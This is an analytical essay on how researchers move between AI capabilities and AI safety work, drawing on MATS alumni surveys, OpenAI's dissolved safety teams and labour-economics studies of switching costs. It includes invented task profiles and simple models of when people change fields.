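OpenAI announced or reportedly made several changes in 2026, but none is a clear case of staff moving into safety. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. That changes whom people report to, but not necessarily what they do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists. thezvi quotes an interview in which Sam Altman,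 OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. Extra computing power helps safety researchers run more experiments, but it does not add people to their teams.

Anthropic's engineers could move quickly because they did not need to look for a job. They already knew the company's code and had access to its systems, and their managers knew what they could do. The company had decided that the work mattered, so nobody had to persuade them to give up a career first. Somebody else had also defined the tasks and what counted as finishing them. An engineer who disliked the work would soon return to their old post, a guarantee that someone changing employers does not have.

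An outsider therefore spends much of the required year finding an employer and proving their ability. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about retraining, because most of the engineers stayed close to work they understood. An internal move from a capabilities team to an interpretability or oversight team would be a better test.

### Skill, supervision and openings

In winter 2023–24, MATS ran short of money before it ran short of mentors' time, so most mentors received fewer fellows than they had asked for. Mentors' time was also scarce. MATS named it as its limiting constraint, and 95 percent of mentors would have made less progress on their own projects if they had taken on one more fellow.

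The fellows who continued into the 2024 extension found few openings. Almost all of the 16 who answered a survey towards the end hoped to join an existing safety organisation. About five months after the extension, MATS heard from 18 fellows and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier company and did. One had joined such a company in a technical job outside safety, and three had no work. These results look worse than the mentors' judgement that 41 percent of the winter fellows could get an offer from a company's safety team, but the groups differ, and fellows who received offers early may never have applied for the extension.

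At least 60 percent of the fellows surveyed worried about their technical readiness, including whether they had the three to five years of engineering experience that leading companies wanted. MATS listed gaps in technical skill and research experience among the common reasons for unsuccessful transitions. An engineer from a capabilities team may already have those years of experience, so this obstacle is much smaller for them than for a recent student.

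A lack of openings limits beginners most, in large part because of the shortage of senior supervisors that employers described to MATS in 2025. More training programmes would produce more applicants but would not ease that shortage unless they also produced people who could supervise.

Experienced capabilities engineers need less supervision and could eventually supervise others, at least in engineering. A lack of skill rarely keeps them out of experimental work. It is more often a barrier to conceptual research, which depends more on judgement than on engineering. Most have either not considered moving into safety research or do not want to, and those who want to move still need an employer with a suitable post.

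## Moving from safety research into capabilities

People use "reverse flow", the movement of people from safety research into capabilities work, to describe three different events. A researcher may take a capabilities job, a company may close a safety team and reassign its members, or safety research may make AI systems more capable without anyone changing jobs. A change of job is the best evidence about skill, because the new employer must have thought the researcher could do the work. A reassignment mainly reflects the company's priorities, and the researcher may keep doing much the same work.

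### Counts of former fellows

The published counts cover people who have been through a safety fellowship. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 2025 and keeps records of their careers. Christopher Clay compiled profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*.

| Count | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of its first four programmes | 1.4 percent reported capabilities work; 78 percent reported alignment or control work, including independent research |
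| Clay's dataset | 647 current and former fellows | About 4.5 percent, or 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams |
| MATS career records | Number not published | Eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 alumni | Most worked at frontier companies, with no split between safety and capabilities |

The 1.4 percent in the 2024 survey is one person. MATS had first published 7 percent and listed five people. Two of them had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and another two had completed it but first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS kept the two late respondents on its list alongside the one person it had counted. Two of these three people named pretraining at Anthropic as their work, which is capabilities work by any definition, since pretraining is the stage in which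 a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Including both late respondents gives three people out of 74, or 4.1 percent. MATS considers that figure misleading because several other alumni also answered late and are missing from the 74.

Nonresponse matters more, because the 72 respondents were only 46 percent of those eligible and about 85 alumni did not reply. Alumni working on pretraining may be less willing to answer a survey from a safety fellowship. If 10 percent of the 85 were in capabilities work, the share among all eligible alumni would be about 6 percent. Respondents also labeled their own work. Those on safety teams at large AI companies usually chose "alignment/control", but some also chose capabilities.

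Clay describes his results as a rough guide. He sorted the profiles quickly, partly with AI tools and partly by eye, and had no formal definition of work in AI safety. His figure could be too high, because some jobs outside the safety teams may be in policy or security and have nothing to do with making models more capable. It could also be too low, because the dataset includes fellowships in governance and journalism, whose alumni seldom have the skills for a capabilities job. MATS accounts for only 218 of the 647 people, and if all 30 had come from MATS, they would be 14 percent of its alumni in the dataset. Clay could also find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to do so.

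The ratio of eight to one from MATS's career records is the highest of the three estimates. It means that 11 percent of alumni working in either safety or capabilities work on capabilities. MATS gave the ratio in an online discussion, without a date, a definition or the number of people it covers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80 percent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 10 percent of alumni work on capabilities, or about 45 of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by then, and that another 10 percent do something else.

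This calculation is rough, since the two figures may use different definitions. But career records are likely to show more capabilities work than the 2024 survey did, because they can include people who ignore surveys and because alumni have had longer to change jobs. The 80 percent comes from a recruitment post, where MATS had an obvious reason to emphasise the people who stayed. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, also a recruitment post, gives the same figure for alumni who graduated before 2025.

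The 2025 survey cannot settle the matter. MATS breaks down 106 of its 123 respondents by cohort, and its table implies that about 81 percent worked at a frontier company and 95 percent at an AI safety organisation. At least three quarters would have to be in both categories. That is possible if alumni on company safety teams count twice, but the text gives a lower range of 50 to 80 percent or more for safety organisations, so either the table or the text is probably wrong. Even an accurate table would not separate safety work from capabilities work, because it would count an interpretability researcher and a pretraining engineer at Anthropic in the same column. MATS also warns that the respondents are mostly its engaged and successful alumni.

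The share of MATS alumni who moved into capabilities work is therefore plausibly between a few percent and a little over 10 percent. All these people were early in their safety careers when they joined a fellowship. The evidence about senior staff consists of individual cases, many of them from one company.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024).

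The team members whose next jobs are on record mostly stayed close to safety research after leaving OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic, where he now co-leads alignment science. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the team's 2023 study of weak supervisors, also went to Anthropic and later co-wrote its study of automated alignment researchers.

Sutskever's case is harder to classify. Fortune (2024) reported that he later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Its name describes both safety and capabilities aims, since the company has to build a superhuman system before it can offer a safe one.

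Other members stayed at OpenAI. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research, and Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that other research groups had absorbed the remaining staff. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members more deeply into its research to achieve its safety objectives, according to NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024).

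None of these accounts describes what each person did next. A researcher who joins a group that trains models might test whether they are honest or help raise their benchmark scores, and either would fit OpenAI's statement. The company also kept some alignment work going. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that John Schulman, a co-founder who specialised in large language models, became scientific lead for alignment, and that OpenAI employed other safety staff on various teams. The end of the Superalignment team is therefore poor evidence that its members turned to capabilities, though it is good evidence that OpenAI no longer wanted a separate group for this work.

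When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He did not leave because he lacked the skill for the work or had lost interest in it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept its promise to give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account and said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A shortage like this can make a good safety researcher unproductive without any change in their ability.

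OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the other members moved to different teams. OpenAI said the team helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so probably few of its members were alignment researchers who could apply their technical skills to capabilities work.

### Researchers who changed jobs

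Schulman is one of the few senior people who clearly moved in both directions. Three months after he took over alignment research at OpenAI, he left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In February 2025 he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a new company that develops AI models. He had built his reputation on training methods long before he led alignment research, so his career shows that a short time in safety did not prevent him from returning to work he already knew. It is much weaker evidence that someone trained mainly in safety could move into capabilities research.

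Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize. They announced the company in April 2025, saying it would make simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Their stated goal was to automate the whole economy. They argued that this would bring rapid growth and much higher living standards, and pointed out that the market was enormous because it included everything employers pay in wages.

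The founders' skills transferred well because a simulated workplace is a training environment, which has the same parts as an evaluation. But Epoch AI, where they had worked, studies where AI is heading more than how to align it. They were moving from the edge of safety research, and an alignment theorist making the same move would have had much more to learn. The founders gave economic reasons for starting the company and did not present it as a way to make AI safer.

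The two MATS alumni who named pretraining at Anthropic are the closest examples in the data of trained alignment researchers moving into capabilities. The published results do not include their reasons. Another alumnus, who was about to join a safety team at Anthropic, explained that they expected to contribute to alignment directly but also wanted engineering experience at a frontier company, a stronger career record and some savings. A few years in such a job would make a later move to a capabilities team fairly easy, because the researcher would already know the company's code and colleagues. The engineers Anthropic moved towards safety and security work in 2026 had the same advantage.

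Many people who leave safety research don't go into capabilities. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he hoped to study poetry. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey researched other subjects as a postdoc and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another wanted to work on AI policy in the US government. A third had been applying for safety jobs for years and had found it too stressful to live on short-term grants. If that person had taken an ordinary machine learning job, the cause would have been the shortage of safety jobs, but a count of people moving from safety to capabilities would not distinguish them from someone who had stopped worrying about AI.

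### Safety research that makes models more capable

In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that "all safety work is capabilities work", giving training on human feedback as an example. He compared AI to a plane, with capabilities research usually seen as the engine and safety research as the steering. He said that once passengers can trust the plane to land where they want, more of them get on and somebody pays for a faster engine.

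The claim that safety research also advances capabilities is most convincing for research that makes models reliable, because customers want reliability too. It is too sweeping when applied to all safety research. A proof that some training method cannot guarantee honesty, for example, gives a developer little to sell. A researcher working on reliability may contribute more to capabilities than a former colleague who left for a minor job in pretraining, but a count of researchers who moved from safety to capabilities would include only the former colleague.

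Kidd doubts that researchers could avoid this effect. They would need a secret laboratory with utterly loyal staff and enormous resources, and would have to keep their results to themselves until the critical moment. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said this sounded like Safe Superintelligence. Kidd thinks the laboratory would need such resources because theory alone does not seem to have been enough to make AI safe. Safety researchers who rejected all experiments on powerful models would avoid speeding up AI, but they might also fail to make it safe.

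He also argues that progress in capabilities helps safety research, including experiments on debate between models. He thinks the safety field was so small at the time that it would have done relatively little with an extra year or two before ChatGPT. Kidd called himself "on the fence" about whether the work on human feedback was worth its effect on capabilities, and like Christiano he thought someone else would probably have developed it anyway.

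One participant in an online discussion of safety training objected that alignment methods that may fail on far more intelligent systems still make current models safe enough to sell, which attracts more investment. On this view, a safety researcher can spend a whole career on alignment and still shorten the time available for the work that matters most. Kidd hopes that current systems can do much of that work. Labenz found that plan uncomfortably close to letting AI improve itself, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too.

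The disagreement depends on how similar current alignment problems are to future ones. If solutions to current problems carry over, some acceleration of capabilities may be justified. If they don't, the researchers are contributing to capabilities even if they never move into capabilities research.

### The argument from the ratio of workforces

A safety fellowship could do more good than harm even if some trainees go into capabilities. Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) gives the main argument. He estimated that one more median MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter, such as image generation, and because safety has more easy problems left to solve. At the lower rate, one extra safety researcher would make up for five people who went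 into capabilities. Five was the most Kidd considered for one cohort, and he thought that number very unlikely.

The same conclusion follows from a simple model based on the size of the two workforces. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives sooner in proportion to the number of capabilities researchers, *C*, and that what matters is how much work the *S* safety researchers finish before then. The amount of safety work finished in time is proportional to:

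- *S* / *C*

A defender of MATS illustrated this in the online discussion with invented numbers. In the example, a programme adds 500 people to each of two fields, which start with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. In this simple model, AI arrives about 5 percent sooner, but safety researchers still finish 43 percent more work by then. One extra researcher increases the safety workforce by 0.1 percent, while increasing the capabilities workforce by the same percentage takes ten.

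In a later comment, MATS put the break-even point closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though it also considered ten reasonable. It reported eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, so the programme would be well above break-even at either ratio.

The calculation depends on the word "median". Research output is very unequal, and one outstanding capabilities researcher could cancel the work of many ordinary safety researchers. With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, that one person would have to be worth this many median capabilities researchers to cancel out the other eight:

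| Capabilities researchers offset by one safety researcher | Break-even value of the one person in capabilities |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40 median researchers |
| 10 | 80 median researchers |
| 100 | 800 median researchers |

A value of 40 is not absurd. Alec Radford plausibly did more for capabilities through generative pre-training than 40 median researchers. Few people have that much influence, but MATS selects strongly for ability and a pretraining team at Anthropic selects again, so the alumni who ended up there are not a random sample of capabilities researchers. Their work is also certainly less marginal than image generation, the example Kidd uses.

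The strongest safety researchers could outweigh many of their colleagues too. Someone who rates candidates for ML4Good, which runs safety training programmes, expects the best three people in a group of 15 often to have more impact than the other 12 combined. The outcome therefore depends on where the strongest few go, and no published count ranks alumni by ability. If both groups were equally strong, this inequality would make no difference on average, and Kidd's argument would still hold. It fails only if capabilities teams attract much stronger people, which is possible but unproven.

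The most serious version of the objection concerns founders. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic owed something to earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI. If those efforts deserve the blame for the companies, they may have done more harm than good. Another participant replied that they should then also get credit for everyone now working on those risks, and that without them the world would face the same dangers with less warning. This person also expected such efforts to affect capabilities much less in future, because AI already attracts so much money and interest from outside the safety field. That prediction seems right for an ordinary fellow, but it is less reassuring about a programme that encourages its best people to start companies, since a new company's effect does not depend on how many researchers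 the field already has.

In another calculation, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd supposed that aligning advanced AI would take as much labour as the Apollo programme, or 810,000 person-years. If AI tools made every researcher 30 times as productive and there were three years left, the field would need about 9,000 people. One commenter thought it a stretch to combine such numbers. Another, Garrett Baker, objected that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people cannot always make it faster.

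Baker's point weakens the argument from the ratio, though he was not discussing reverse flow. Suppose the essential safety research takes 12 years however many people work on it, and dangerous AI is 12.5 years away. Adding 500 people to each field in the earlier example would shorten the time until dangerous AI to about 11.9 years. Safety researchers would do far more work in total but would not finish the essential research in time. The ratio is still a reasonable guide if most safety research can be done in parallel, as the large backlog of experiments at AI companies suggests. It is a worse guide to theoretical work, where one idea often depends on the last.

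Kidd also argued in 2023 that MATS seldom creates capabilities researchers, because most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway. The median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates. MATS also tried to put off people with little interest in safety, for example by asking demanding questions about it in the application. If Kidd is right, a fellow who later joins a capabilities team may have been heading there anyway, and may have done useful safety work first. But one respondent to the 2024 survey said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

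*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises MATS's survey for having no comparison group. MATS could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 10 percent of fellows and 20 percent of these applicants later worked on capabilities, MATS would probably have drawn people away from that work. If the figures were reversed, MATS might have helped people into it. Kidd has resisted admitting fellows at random, partly because mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. A comparison with past applicants would avoid that problem. MATS would only need to find out where the applicants work now and separate those on safety teams from those who make models more capable.

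## What switching costs in each direction

How many people move between capabilities and safety research depends partly on what they lose by moving. One part of that loss is the skill that the new job does not use. Labour economists have measured this part in ordinary occupations, where far more people change jobs.

### Skill that belongs to a task

Economists usually divide skill into general skill, which is useful in any job, and specific skill, which a worker loses on leaving a job. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, add task-specific skill, which keeps its value in any occupation that involves similar tasks. A carpenter keeps more of this skill by becoming a cabinet maker than by becoming a baker. They estimate that task-specific skill accounts for up to 52 percent of wage growth.

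To measure how similar two occupations are, they used four surveys, each of about 30,000 German employees, who reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, teaching or planning. Let *qⱼ* be the fraction of people in one occupation who do task *j*, and *rⱼ* the fraction in another. Then:

- distance = 1 − Σ *qⱼrⱼ* / √(Σ *qⱼ*² × Σ *rⱼ*²)

The distance is 0 if the two occupations involve the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The average across the 64 occupations in the data was 0.24. Paper processing and printing were the closest pair, at 0.002, and the furthest move was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

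*How General is Human Capital?*, an earlier draft by Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), combines these distances with the wage records of West German men from 1975 to 2001. By its calculation, a graduate who loses his job after ten years in one occupation sees his wage fall by 12.3 percent if his next occupation is closer to the old one than in about 90 percent of moves, and by 30.1 percent if it is further away than in about 90 percent of moves.

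By the draft's estimates, each year in an occupation raises a graduate's wage by about 1 percent through skill that is useful only there, and by about 2.3 percent through task-specific skill. If he changes occupation after ten years, he loses the 10 percent from occupation-specific skill wherever he goes. He also loses about a tenth of the 23 percent from task-specific skill in a close move, and nearly nine tenths of it in a distant one. These are calculated losses for people who had to move, and they leave out the loss from leaving a job that suited the person well.

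Workers seem to take the distance between occupations into account when they switch. They moved to similar occupations much more often than if they had chosen at random, and graduates' moves became shorter as their careers went on and they had more to lose. The number of students among MATS's fellows fits this pattern.

### Two invented profiles

The same formula can compare a model-training engineer with an interpretability researcher. The figures below are invented and represent the share of people in each job who regularly do each task.

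| Task | Model-training engineer | Interpretability researcher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging model code | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Running large training jobs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Comparing models on benchmarks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Examining activations | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Testing explanations of a model's behaviour | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Writing up results | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

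The products add up to 1.92. The squares of the engineer's figures add up to 2.59, and the squares of the researcher's figures add up to 3.25. The distance is therefore 1 − 1.92/√(2.59 × 3.25), or about 0.34.

That is above the German average of 0.24, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the distance depends on how finely a survey divides the work. Suppose a survey covered only programming, analysis and writing, and each job's score in a group was its highest figure for any task in that group. The engineer would score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the researcher 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The distance would fall to about 0.06. The German survey's 19 tasks were broad enough to cover bakers and accountants, so it would probably put these two jobs very close together. The most common move among graduates in that survey was between engineering and chemistry or physics, which is surely a bigger change.

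Measured by wages, the loss of skill in such a move is therefore probably closer to 12 percent than to 30. It could be lower still, because much of what an engineer knows about training language models is useful to both employers. A move from model training to agent foundations would change an engineer's tasks much more, because hardly anyone in agent foundations runs training jobs.

The formula also gives the same distance in both directions, although switching may be harder in one direction than the other. It measures how many people do a task, not how hard the task is to learn. In the invented profiles, the engineer mainly has to learn to examine activations and test explanations, and can practise both on a small model. The researcher has to learn to run large training jobs, and may have nowhere to practise, since few people outside the largest companies can run one.

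### Scientists who change subject

Wages reflect what employers will pay for, which may differ from research quality. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) looks at research more directly. For millions of papers, it compares the journals each paper cites with those its authors had cited before. Its "pivot" score also runs from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap.

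They then checked how often a paper was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. The figure was 7.4 percent for papers closest to the researchers' earlier work and 2.2 percent for those furthest from it. The penalty also appeared in patents, and it had grown over five decades. Because people who choose to pivot may differ from those who stay, the team also studied events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic. In those cases too, larger pivots were associated with lower impact.

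In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data and breadth of a preprint of this work but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

Measuring pivots by the journals a researcher cites matters a great deal in machine learning, because a paper on pretraining and a paper on sparse autoencoders may cite much the same conferences. A researcher who moved from one topic to the other would hardly register as having pivoted. The move may be as small as it looks, in which case the penalty should be slight, or the measure may miss most of what changed. The study cannot determine which. It is more informative about a move into conceptual work, where the literature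 is different, though much of that literature consists of forum posts that a database of journals leaves out.

Citations are also an odd measure of success in safety research, where a proof that a training method can fail might matter a lot but interest only a few dozen people. Reputation affects citations too, since readers are more likely to notice a paper by someone they know. Part of the penalty may therefore come from having no reputation in the new area, even when the work is equally good. That is still a disadvantage for someone deciding whether to move, but retraining would not remove it.

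In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020), an economist at Harvard Business School, studied what it would take to persuade a scientist to change direction. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes invites applications on a narrow topic. Myers (2019) writes in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that the calls he studied each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a topic such as paediatric brain tumours.

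For each call, Myers measured how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier publications and recorded whether the scientist applied. Scientists who worked on less similar topics had to weigh the chance of a grant against the effort of changing direction. Myers compared how strongly applications responded to money and to topic similarity, and used this to estimate how much money makes up for a given change of direction.

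For a change of 30 percent, which was common in the data, a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million, much more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

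The similarity of a topic to scientists' past work affected whether they applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect on applications that being at the 80th percentile did, so interest fell steeply even among scientists whose work was closer to the topic than most.

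Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The dollar figures do not apply to machine learning. A biomedical grant pays for staff, equipment and years of experiments, and none of the $4 million is a personal reward. The scientists also chose their own topics, whereas a company can assign an engineer to a new team. An engineer who changes subject keeps the same programming tools and perhaps the same computers, while a biologist may have to rebuild a laboratory.

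Similarity probably matters in AI research too. Vael Gates's interviews suggested that machine learning researchers prefer projects close to their current work. The fading effect means that some established researchers who are paid to try alignment may return to their old subjects when the money ends. But paying for a move can still be worthwhile. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of the research.

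He inferred the $4 million cost from scientists' choices, so it combines all their reasons for declining a new topic. The topic may waste their skill, bore them or confuse the committee that decides on their promotion, and his method can't separate these reasons.

### Pay, standing and computing power

Lower pay is probably the largest cost of moving from a frontier company to a nonprofit or government safety team. In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed the impression this gave, saying such offers were for a few senior people. Neither man is a neutral source, since both were competing for the same staff. The typical engineer earned far less, but a nonprofit still has no shares to offer and cannot match offers like these.

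The pay gap should be much smaller within one company, where interpretability and pretraining researchers can hold the same shares. One MATS alumnus who was about to join a safety team at Anthropic listed savings among the reasons, so at least some people regard company safety jobs as well paid. A capabilities team may still offer more to the few people it most wants to keep. Advertised salary ranges would not show this, because companies can negotiate shares and bonuses separately.

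Broader labour-market data do not help much. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI vacancies pay substantially more than comparable jobs outside AI. That premium is relevant to people who leave AI altogether, but it does not measure the pay difference between safety and capabilities jobs.

People who switch in either direction may lose seniority. Safety employers told MATS in 2025 that they were short of people who could supervise others, so an experienced engineer who moves to safety may keep much of their rank in an engineering role. Someone who led research on pretraining is more likely to step down, because they have not yet shown that they can choose good safety questions. A safety researcher who moves to capabilities may never have worked on a very large training run and could have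 to start in a junior role. People moving in either direction may also lack references that the new employer trusts.

A capabilities researcher's publication record loses some of its value in a move to safety research. In its 2026 selection formula, for example, MATS discounted research experience not directly relevant to the proposed work. Some capabilities researchers also have little work they can show, because companies keep their best methods secret. For researchers moving from safety to capabilities, an experimental safety paper can show that they train models well and measure them carefully, but an essay on a possible failure of future systems is worth much less to a pretraining team.

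People who move into safety usually have less access to computing power, especially if they leave a frontier company. Safety teams inside those companies can also run short of it, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, though a company can change its priorities quickly. How much this matters depends on the project, since some interpretability experiments need very little computing power and a theorist may need none.

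People who leave safety research for capabilities work may be giving up a field they chose because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and friends and former colleagues may disapprove of the new job. Money does not easily make up for these losses. People who move the other way may gain a sense of purpose but lose the respect of colleagues who think the danger is exaggerated.

| Cost | Moving into safety research | Moving into capabilities research | Within one company |
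|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Often a large cut at a nonprofit or in government | Usually a rise from those employers | Probably a small difference for most people |
| Seniority | Lower for research leads, less so for engineers | Lower for people without experience of large systems | Reduced, because managers know the person |
| Publication record | Counts for less the further it is from the new topic | Experimental work counts, conceptual work much less | Matters less than known performance |
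| Computing power | Usually less, sometimes much less | Usually more | Depends on the company's priorities |
| Conviction and standing | A gain for people who care about safety | A loss for people who care about safety | Remains in both directions |

Apart from conviction and standing, most of these obstacles are greater for people entering safety research than for people leaving it, and most are smaller for those who stay with the same employer. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, and comparing pay in particular requires figures that companies keep private.

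### What counts of movers can show

Given these costs, one might expect a larger share of safety researchers than of capabilities researchers to switch fields each year. Raw counts could easily hide this difference because capabilities research is a much larger field. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and 2 percent of each group switches every year. Then 200 people enter safety research and 20 leave it. The counts alone might suggest that entering is ten times as easy as leaving, even though researchers in both groups are equally likely to switch.

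Equal rates do not prove equal costs either, because the fields have different numbers of jobs. Gathmann and Schönberg handled this problem by comparing real moves with random ones, in which the chance of joining an occupation depended only on its size. To apply this method to the invented fields, suppose a tenth of the people in each field leave their jobs every year and take one of the 11,000 jobs at random. Of the 1,000 people leaving capabilities jobs, one in 11, or about 91, would take jobs in safety. Of the 100 leaving safety jobs, ten in 11, also about 91, would take jobs in capabilities.

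Random moves would therefore send equal numbers of people in each direction. The 200 people entering safety are more than twice the number expected by chance, and the 20 leaving are less than a quarter of it. The same data seem to show no preference if we compare how likely each person is to move, but a strong preference for safety if we adjust for the number of jobs on each side. Neither comparison measures how much money or effort a move takes.

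Li and colleagues used a related method on real data from a database of about 535 million employment records. They kept the number of AI workers leaving each sector fixed and compared where they went with where workers outside AI went. In the United States in 2022, more AI workers moved into technology firms than this baseline predicted, whichever sector they came from.

Their data cannot answer the question about safety, however, because they identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions and did not separate safety from capabilities work. They also counted only moves between companies with different ultimate owners, which excludes anyone who moved from a pretraining team to an alignment team within the same company. Those internal moves may be the easiest and therefore the most common. Hiring has also become more concentrated. The tenth of firms that hired most received 73.0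 percent of the AI workers who changed companies in 2022, up from 55.8 percent in 2010. If the same firms employ both kinds of researcher, a person's employer is becoming a weaker indicator of which kind of work they do.

Only a small share of MATS alumni seem to have gone into capabilities work. It is tempting to conclude that their skills do not transfer, or that they have no wish to leave. A simple model shows why the rate cannot decide between these explanations. Let *B* be what a person would gain each year in pay and conditions, *S* the value of the skill they would lose, and *M* what staying in work they believe in is worth to them. Suppose they move if:

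- *B* > *S* + *M*

Take two invented safety researchers who could each gain $100,000 a year:

| | Skill lost (*S*) | Motivation to stay (*M*) | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | Stays |
| Researcher B | $10,000 | $110,000 | $120,000 | Stays |

A and B both stay, and both miss the threshold by the same amount, so counting leavers doesn't distinguish them. But a course that halved the loss of skill would reduce A's total to $60,000, and A would leave. B's total would fall only to $115,000, so B would stay. If both lost faith in safety research, only B would leave.

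The model leaves out employers. A researcher who wants a capabilities job and could do it well is still counted as a stayer if nobody makes an offer. The same problem affects the count of people entering safety research, where there are few openings and many applicants.

Even a high rate of leaving safety research would be weak evidence of how hard it is to enter, because many safety researchers trained in machine learning first and return to something they know when they leave. Gathmann and Schönberg's measure of experience captures this difference by counting the years a worker spent in every earlier occupation, with each occupation's years reduced in proportion to its distance from the current one.

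Suppose an engineer spends five years training models and then moves to interpretability, and the distance between the two fields is 0.34 (an invented figure). About 66 percent of the engineer's experience carries over, so they start with credit for 3.3 years. If they return to model training after two years, the original five years count in full and 66 percent of the two interpretability years adds 1.3, for a total of 6.3. The return is much easier than the first move, although the distance is the same. A researcher who had spent all seven years in interpretability would start model training with credit for only 4.6 years.

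The calculation assumes that skills don't fade or go out of date, which is optimistic in a field that changes this fast. But it explains why a return like John Schulman's is such weak evidence about anyone who started in safety.

Researchers who leave safety for capabilities work are also a selected group. If 50 of 1,000 safety researchers leave and do well, they are probably the 50 with the most relevant skills or the weakest attachment to the field. Their experience does not show how the other 950 would do, and it shows even less about the 10,000 capabilities researchers who might move into safety.

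### Separating skill from pay and motivation

The most direct evidence on skill would be how well people perform after they move. Reviewers could compare work from movers' first, second and third years with work by equally experienced people already in the field, without knowing who had produced it. If movers started behind and caught up within a year, retraining would be enough to make up for the lost skill. If they were still behind after three years, either they would lack something harder to learn or they would have been weaker from the start.

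People who choose to move complicate the comparison. Gathmann and Schönberg therefore also examined workers who lost their jobs when their plants closed. These workers had to move, though they still chose where to go. A company that disbands a safety team creates a similar situation. Someone could follow the team's members into their next jobs and compare those who joined alignment, product and pretraining teams. One closure would not be enough, because such teams are small and the members with the most options may resign before the company reassigns them.

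Gathmann and Schönberg also considered whether taste alone could explain their results. Taste could explain why people move between similar jobs, but not why wages before and after a move are more closely related when the occupations are similar, because people would accept lower pay to keep doing tasks they like. For graduates, the partial correlation between the two wages was about 0.37 for the closest tenth of moves and 0.15 for the most distant tenth. The same check would be possible in AI if companies released pay records that identified each person's team.

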